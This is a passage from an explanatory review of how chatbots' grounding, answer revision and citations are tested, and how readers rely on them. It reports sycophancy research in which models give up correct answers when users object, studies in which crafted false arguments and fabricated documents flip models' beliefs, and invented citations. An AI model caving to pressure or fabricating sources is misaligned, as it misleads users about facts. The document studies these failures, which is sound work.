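Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use the same pair under other names. In their example of an unwarranted revision, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then calls him a poet after the user asks if it is sure. In their example of a warranted revision, another model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note.

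Suppose four chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A tester objects to the right answers without giving a reason, and presents good evidence against the 40 wrong ones.

| Chatbot | Warranted revision | Unwarranted revision | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38/40 = 95% | 54/60 = 90% | 92 |
| B | 4/40 = 10% | 3/60 = 5% | 7 |
| C | 34/40 = 85% | 6/60 = 10% | 40 |
| D | 10/40 = 25% | 30/60 = 50% | 40 |

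Chatbot A has the highest warranted rate because it agrees with almost everything, and Chatbot B has the lowest unwarranted rate because it almost never changes its mind. The total number of changes is no better a measure, since C and D both changed 40 answers, but C finished with 88 right and D with 40.

Some real models come close to these extremes. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, adopted every option a user suggested, right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave up only 3.9% of its right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, but accepted only 31.6% of correct suggestions. The users gave no evidence for their suggestions, so a model that accepted a correct one was recognising the right answer rather than weighing evidence.

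Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a good revision. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) judges a revision by its outcome, so it counts any change from right to wrong as harmful. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a revision by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Their standard is fairer to the model, but it requires someone to decide how good the evidence was.

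### The same question every day

The simplest test of consistency is to ask the same question again, word for word. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims, ten times each, and asked whether each was true. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), ChatGPT judged several claims true five times and false five times. A tester can score consistency as the share of answer pairs that match. For an even split of ten answers, 20 of the 45 pairs match, or 44%. This score doesn't measure accuracy, since a chatbot that gave the same wrong answer ten times would score 100%.

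Answers to a question repeated over weeks are harder to assess because the right answer may change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks and published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, assessing factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

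The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the questions began in mid-July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings. It describes several of the errors:

- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.
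- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers. The figure had been £9.95 since June 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to 1 August (14,526) and subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316), but forgot to remove those of 1 August.

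A consistency score would penalise the football answers, which changed although the facts hadn't, but not DeepSeek's answer, which stayed the same after the facts changed. Full Fact therefore needs its separate measure of timeliness. A separate problem is that Gemini calculated its own figure for small boats instead of citing the official statistics, so a user who tried to look it up would not have found it.

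Full Fact also found that some chatbots gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and attributed claims to sources inconsistently. One model abandoned a coherent answer. But the answers were usually right, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive political questions. Chris Morris, the charity's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that the chatbots use the same confident tone whether an answer is correct, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet.

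Five chatbots answering 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers, so a handful of striking errors is weak evidence of how often a user would encounter one. If each chatbot answers each question only once a day, it is also hard to tell whether a change came from a model update, new search results or chance. Asking each question ten times a day would help, because differences within a day would mostly reflect chance.

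### "Are you sure?"

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user who is wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which just asking models whether they were sure made them change 46% of their answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks.

As in the tests with hints, some answers would have changed anyway. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) therefore replay every conversation without the objection and subtract the changes that still occur. Even without an objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long calculations in their arithmetic test.

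The study tested eleven recent models in about 760,000 replays. The main question set was 240 short moral cases in which the model had to say whether an action was wrong. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others only questioned the answer. The figures are percentage points above the replays without an objection.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
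|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 would rank as the steadiest of these four models on a benchmark that used only the first kind of objection, but third on one that used only the second. Across ten of the models, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Averages also don't show how much the results depend on the question. Sonnet 5's answers moved by 92 points on the ten cases where it was least decided, compared with 25.5 points overall. Claude Opus 5's answers did not move even on cases where it was undecided.

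The arithmetic questions can show whether a changed answer was an improvement, but the moral cases can't, because they have no agreed answers. When a user questioned its answer, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 points. Under most of the polite objections, it began to write out the calculation again, and when it did, it usually reached the correct result. When a user stated the opposite answer, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any calculation.

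So an objection without evidence can still be a good reason to check. If a model then corrects a wrong answer, neither of the two revision rates includes the change, but a combined rate counts it as caving. According to *PARROT* (2025), the benchmark SycEval reported an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, and most of those changes were from wrong to right.

Most of these tests stop after one objection. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user keeps disagreeing and adapts to the replies, while a judge model scores how firmly the tested model holds its position at each turn. Every model tested gave up its position more often as the conversation got longer, so a test with one objection will miss some failures. The result also depends on what the user is insisting on. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors* reports that the Brennan Center for Justice found leading chatbots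 kept rejecting conspiracy theories about vote rigging however often users repeated them. Developers have had good reason to prepare their models for those claims, so a chatbot could hold firm on them but give way on an obscure point of tenancy law.

Models can give in to a user's objection even when they have a source document. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models fixed evidence along with each question. More evidence helped when the user was neutral, but many models moved away from the evidence when the user disagreed. A model could therefore do well on a grounding test such as FACTS, where no user disagrees with it, and still abandon a supported answer in conversation.

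### Supplying real evidence

Ma and colleagues measured both revision rates on four small open models. For the unwarranted rate, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. For the warranted rate, the model received a note with relevant evidence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. In a variant, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

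| Model | Unwarranted revision | Warranted revision, reference note | Warranted revision, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

These averages probably understate how well the models use good evidence. On the question set about common misconceptions, one of four, the models corrected only 7% to 17% of their wrong answers when given the reference notes, compared with 59% to 90% on the other sets. The researchers had to build the notes for that set from whole Wikipedia pages, and some of those notes may not have settled the question.

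Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, such training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 changed its answers without good reason by 33 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model changed them with good reason by 49 to 54 points. Training on both goals at once helped but didn't always remove the conflict.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in much stronger models. They added a suggested answer to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 barely distinguished between the two, adopting 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished more, adopting 78% and 98%, but still followed the user most of the time.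 A test that measured only how often models adopt the user's suggestions would make Opus look far better than Sonnet, but would miss how rarely Opus adopted suggestions from credible sources.

Opus's low figure may not be a fault, because a prompt that says a textbook gives another answer is only a claim about a textbook, and a model with good reasons for its own answer might fairly discount it. Shapira and colleagues note that models may differ in how firmly they hold their first answers. But when they told the same model not to defer to users, it also followed credible sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A developer who reports only a fall in sycophancy may therefore also have made the model less responsive to credible sources.

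The conflict may be avoidable. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reduces a model's attention to user pressure in its input and increases its attention to evidence. In conversations where the two conflicted, this raised correct updating by an average of 13.2 points over the best prompt-only method.

### How much an objection should count

In most of these tests, a person has decided in advance which messages are evidence and which are pressure. *Resist and Update* (2026) replaces that decision with a calculation. It states how reliable the user is, so the same objection can be strong evidence in one case and worthless in another. For a yes-or-no question, if the user is right with probability *r* and disagrees with the model:

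new odds of the model's answer = old odds × (1 − r) / r

Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1.

| How often the user is right | New odds | Confidence the chatbot should have |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 60% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

The chatbot should ignore the first user, keep its answer but become less confident for the second, and change its answer for the third. Neither revision rate measures the drop in confidence. The calculation assumes that the user and the chatbot make mistakes independently, and in ordinary use the chatbot has no reliability figure.

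*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) directly measures changes in models' confidence in scientific hypotheses. On average, every model became more confident after supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence, but the confidence of some models changed too much, including that of a version of Qwen3 that did no reasoning first.

### False evidence

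A system that revises its answers in response to evidence can also give up a right answer when shown a bad argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, each model answered the question and, if it was right, was shown its own earlier argument without being told who wrote it. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers, and the other models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3%. When GPT-5.1 was told it had written the argument, its rate rose to 30.4%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may be higher than users would see with reasoning on.

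Fabricated documents can be even more persuasive. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) refined false evidence in rounds to make it more convincing, and a single item from the third round raised GPT-5's belief score for a false claim to 85.4%.

A model that can't look anything up may have no good reason to reject a well-made forgery. The tenancy chatbot was right to accept the new law that the tenant pasted in, but it would probably have accepted an invented law just as readily. A better test would give the system a search tool and a mixture of real and forged documents, then record whether it checked them before revising its answer.

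### Asking what a claim is based on

A user can also ask what a claim is based on without disputing it. A tester can then check whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, and whether the system withdraws the claim if it can't find a source. The second check matters because models tend to build on their earlier citations. In HalluHard, for example, wrong references reappeared in later turns.

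*DERELAB* (2026) comes close to testing whether a model acts on what it recognises as evidence against a claim. It gives models a conclusion followed by new information, then asks how the information affects the conclusion and whether the conclusion still follows. Several models correctly said that the information weakened the conclusion but, in the same reply, said that the conclusion still followed. A user who asked such a model only how the information affected the conclusion would get a sensible answer and could wrongly assume that the model had acted on it.

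### After the conversation ends

All of these tests of revision end with the conversation. If the tenant persuades the chatbot that the deadline is now 30 days, the tests don't show whether the chatbot will still say so in a new conversation, or whether the neighbour who asks the same question will get the old figure. *BeliefShift* (2026) follows models across several sessions, but it measures how well they track changes in the user's beliefs.

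Corrections can reach other users through the web. Before the American elections in November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Google AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas politician. According to UA.News, the same tools cited professional fact-checkers once the story had been widely debunked. This requires somebody to publish a correction that the search component can find, and most mistakes that users notice are unlikely to get one.

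A tester could measure whether corrections spread to other users by correcting a chatbot from one account, then asking the same question from another account a day later and again a month later. Ideally, only corrections the developer has checked would spread, since otherwise anyone could change what the chatbot tells everyone else. The test would therefore need false corrections as well as true ones.

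## Whether readers notice missing support

The chatbot withdrew its 60-day deadline because the tenant found the new law and pasted it in. A tenant who relied on the fluent answer and the link beside the figure would have missed the actual deadline. Tests of the chatbot alone can't show whether more tenants would check the law or rely on the answer.

Liu, Zhang and Liang found that the search chatbots whose answers raters found most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. Average usefulness ranged only from 4.34 out of 5 for Bing Chat to 4.62 for YouChat, and its correlation with citation precision was −0.96. With four chatbots, two unrelated measures would correlate this strongly about 4% of the time. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect the pattern arises because chatbots that copy closely from a page cite it accurately but write less helpful answers. If so, raters preferred answers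 that strayed further from their sources' wording, which also gave the chatbots more chances to make mistakes.

This comparison can't show what a citation does to a reader, because the chatbots differed in many other ways.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers test the effect of one feature of an answer by writing versions that differ only in that feature. Two versions might make the same claim, but one has three links and the other has none, or only one opens with "I am not sure". The researchers randomly assign the versions to readers, then record how much each reader trusts the answer, whether they open a source, and what they decide.

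Trust is the easiest of these to measure but the hardest to interpret, because more trust is good only when the answer is right. Many researchers therefore study whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

Good decisions = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers

Suppose three readers each see the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

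| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80/80 | 0/20 | 80% |
| B | 60/80 | 15/20 | 75% |
| C | 76/80 | 10/20 | 86% |

Reader A accepts every answer. Reader B catches the most errors but makes fewer good decisions than A, because B also rejects 20 correct answers. A warning label that made A behave like B would cut overreliance by three quarters but lower the share of good decisions.

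This formula treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful, as it might be with a drug dose, B does best of the three.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search engine had matched to the finished answer. For others, they were pages taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

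Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their regression implies an increase of about 0.39 points for a relevant citation and 0.13 for a random one, but it doesn't test the second figure directly. It also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

The gap between relevant and random citations is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they hovered over it to reveal the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, they could not tell whether a citation was random, so part of the gap probably reflects differences between the groups of people. It is safer to conclude that citation marks raised trust by about 0.4 points and that participants rarely checked where they led.

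In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger and more tightly controlled test. They took answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and showed them to 4,927 American adults. The text was identical in every condition. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and readers spent about six seconds longer on each page.

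For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they altered only one link per answer, and readers couldn't have noticed it without opening any links.

Both effects are small, and neither experiment required participants to accept or reject an answer. The experiments show that citations, good or bad, reassure people slightly, but they don't measure how many bad decisions result.

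### Tone and length

A reader who doesn't open the sources has to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

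They then measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the readers.

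Readers were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was further from the true share of right answers. The study groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

Calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 60 answers and 60% sure of another 40, and half of each group is correct. The reader's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration errors came mostly from overconfidence.

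In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers responded sensibly to tone, becoming much less confident when they read "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this task, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

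This suggests that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence could help. When the researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, readers' judgements were noticeably more accurate. No participant used such a system, so the study can't show whether people would keep paying attention to the hedges after seeing hundreds of them.

The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Wording matched to that confidence would sound too certain on hard tasks, where readers most need a warning.

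### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as confidence. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages.

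The last column below is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped more, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But even the best version scored barely above the 50% that people would have gotten by accepting every answer.

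This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one. Some participants who accepted a wrong answer probably believed it already. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

The best display also depends on how accurate the system is. If readers kept these habits with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would make good decisions on 69% of answers with sources alone and 74% with both, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. Real readers would presumably learn to trust such a system more, but the example shows that rejecting right answers does more harm as systems improve.

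Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but people still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

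When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link still usually gave the wrong answer. They rejected Theta's answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect that those who clicked were already more suspicious.

In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them showed another misunderstanding, treating its responses as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answer. The faithfulness tests described earlier give little reason to read the responses this way.

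### What people say they check

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Experiments that record behaviour find much less:

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
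|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Resting the mouse on a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, tested nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and got results similar to those of the larger studies. They asked participants to judge how accurate the answers were and gave no instructions about the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. With only 12 participants, all students, the study is weak evidence on its own.

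The survey and the experiments don't necessarily conflict. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check "sometimes". People also check in ways that aren't recorded as clicks, and a quarter of the survey's respondents described comparing answers with other sources.

Eleven percent said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Checking this way works only if wrong answers look different from right ones. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers' suspicions were only slightly more accurate than guesses.

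### The cost of a check

Ignoring a source can be reasonable, because checking takes time. HalluHard's two annotators spent ten hours on some 120 claims about research papers, or roughly five minutes per claim. On Theta's trivia questions, people who opened a source spent about one minute longer than those who didn't. At five minutes each, checking the citations in a research report with 100 links would take more than eight hours.

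A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from acting on it > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes £2 worth of a reader's time, 5% of claims are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than £2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = £50. A tenant should check a deadline that would cost more than that to miss, but someone settling an argument about a film probably shouldn't bother. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the threshold would rise to £250.

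Sensible readers will check less as models improve, so low click rates on citations don't by themselves prove that people are careless. But readers don't know how likely a particular claim is to be wrong. A system that showed which claims were doubtful would let them spend the same checking time where errors were more likely. A direct link to the relevant passage would make each check faster.

Experts face the same problem. In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers said they had little guidance on checking citations, although several had become warier as AI-generated references grew more common. One approach was to put the most effort into checking the most important citations. Reviewers saw that AI could speed up the work but were reluctant to rely on its judgements, which would also need checking.

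### Invented cases in court

Courts provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that analysed it. The database grew by an average of about five entries a day between those dates, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

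The count can't show how often people fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings drew on AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, excludes mere allegations, with a few exceptions. It probably also misses many citations to real cases that don't support the argument, because a judge has to read the case to discover the problem, while a search is enough to reveal that a case was invented.

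The cases are still striking because a lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in a minute or two, and a fake one can bring a penalty and public embarrassment. By the formula above, almost any doubt would justify checking. Many of the lawyers involved may have put the chance of an invented case near zero, though the count doesn't show whether they did.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persists despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

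### Displays that make evidence easier to see

Adding sources to an AI's answer can help readers make better decisions, but it can also make them more confident when the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it raised the share of good decisions by about eight percentage points. When the AI's answer was wrong, sources also raised readers' confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65% to 47%, and to 26% when the answer included both sources and an explanation.

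Li and Aral tested highlighting that marked statements with supporting evidence online in green and those with conflicting evidence in orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Lower trust may have been the right response, since the orange marks pointed to real conflicts, though Li and Aral present it as a drawback of revealing uncertainty. Readers rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the marked statements or everything in the answer. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its weaknesses, did not measurably change trust.

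The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three other interventions. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Like the warning label, they seem to have made people reject more answers without making them much better at choosing which to reject. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision.

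A useful test of a display therefore has to measure readers' decisions and confidence separately. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares tools for judging AI answers and records how long people take, how often they judge an answer correctly, how confident they are and how often they accept the answer. The labels that Sarkar and colleagues propose for different kinds of support would need a similar test, because readers might use a label such as "direct quotation" to guide their checking or might rely on it instead of checking.

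Many chatbots simply display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues mostly knew this already and didn't find such notices helpful. They preferred reminders to check the results, and some wanted to know how to check them quickly.

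## How far benchmark scores can be trusted as measures of grounding

A reader who doesn't check individual answers can still choose a chatbot by its reputation, which depends partly on benchmark scores. Those scores are a good guide only if the benchmarks measure what they are named for.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Consistent scores aren't enough, because a candidate may get the same mark on a written driving test every time and the mark may still be poor evidence of how they drive.

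Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. After filtering, 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 papers that introduced a relevant benchmark.

| What the paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
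| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts that researchers still dispute. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so it isn't direct evidence about FACTS or AA-Omniscience.

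The review recommends that a benchmark measure only the ability it claims to measure, which is difficult with grounding. Fan and colleagues point out that a test with a supplied document partly measures how well a model follows the instruction to use only that document. A model that adds a well-known fact from its training will fail even if it read the document perfectly. This is a good objection to using such a test to measure how often a model makes things up, but it matters less to someone who wants every sentence to be traceable to the document.

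### Whether the tests agree

Two benchmarks that test the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks that test different concepts should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this holds by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The study dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to answer format, and sorted the rest by the concept each was meant to test.

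Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of each kind agreed with one another, so the two kinds may not be measuring separate abilities. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers sorted scoring formats into just two categories, judge models and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

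Groundedness was not one of the study's eleven concepts, but the finding about format is still a reason for caution, because judge models score most of the tests of long answers described so far. If two of those tests agree, it may be because their judge models give higher scores to the same kind of writing.

The FACTS results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 allow a small check of this kind. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the same models on two tests, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The first step is to rank all 15 models on the Grounding test and on the Parametric test of recall, and square each difference in rank:

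| Model | Rank on Grounding | Rank on Parametric | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14 | 4 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 3 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 14 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The other ten models | | | 154 |
| Total | | | 402 |

Correlation = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × (15² − 1)) = 0.28

The figure is rough because it comes from so few models, and values from about −0.3 to 0.7 would be compatible with these results. Some of the disagreement may also come from the tests' formats, since one grades long answers against a document and the other matches short answers to a reference.

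Recalling facts and keeping to a document are different skills, so a low correlation between the two tests doesn't mean either is faulty. It does make their average hard to interpret. o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have nearly the same average (46.7 and 46.4), but o3 scored 36.2% on Grounding and 57.1% on Parametric, while Claude scored 62.1% and 30.6%. The averages wouldn't help someone choose between the two models for summarising contracts, which depends on keeping to the document.

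The suite's overall score, the FACTS Score, is the average of the scores on these two tests and two others, one on search and one on images. The four tests are weighted equally, but Parametric scores range over 61 points and Search scores over only 24, so Parametric has more influence on how the models rank. The overall ranking correlates at 0.92 with the Parametric ranking and at 0.52 with the Grounding ranking. A high FACTS Score is therefore better evidence that a model remembers facts than that it keeps to its sources. Cheng and colleagues advise looking at the four results separately.

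The ranking of grounding scorers can largely reverse from one dataset to another. Ding and colleagues' audit of attribution scorers compared eight scorers, which form 28 pairs. In 23 of those pairs, the scorer that did better on the dataset of short claims did worse on the dataset of long answers.

### One model, error rates from 1% to 72%

The largest disagreement is over how often a single model hallucinates. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results for a version that reasons before answering and a faster one that doesn't. Fan and colleagues later tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. The versions without reasoning may not be identical, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. None of the models in this table could search the web:

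| Test | What counts as an error | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | A false claim | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| LongFact, people, places and other objects | A false claim | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| FActScore biographies | A false claim | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| SimpleQA | A wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 40% | 47% |
| HalluHard | Mostly a claim whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it | 64.8% | 71.8% |

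The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and the fourth from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For LongFact and the biographies, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each answer and look them up on the web.

Part of the gap comes from the questions. LongFact's questions are about subjects that the web covers thoroughly, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The choice of questions can have a large effect on the error rate. Using the same grading procedure for both, OpenAI measured o3's error rate at 5.9% on LongFact's concepts and 24.2% on the biographies.

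Requiring citations adds another way to fail. A claim passes OpenAI's check if the grader can confirm it from any source, but in HalluHard the model must name a supporting source, from memory if it has no search. A model could correctly describe how a drug works but cite the wrong guideline, and the claim would count as a hallucination. A *Nature* article quoted on the website HumanProgress reports another test in which GPT-5, working offline, got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as the older GPT-4o. On LongFact's questions about people and places, however, GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 offline, with 1.1% of its claims false. The better choice of model might therefore have depended on whether a user wanted true statements or sources.

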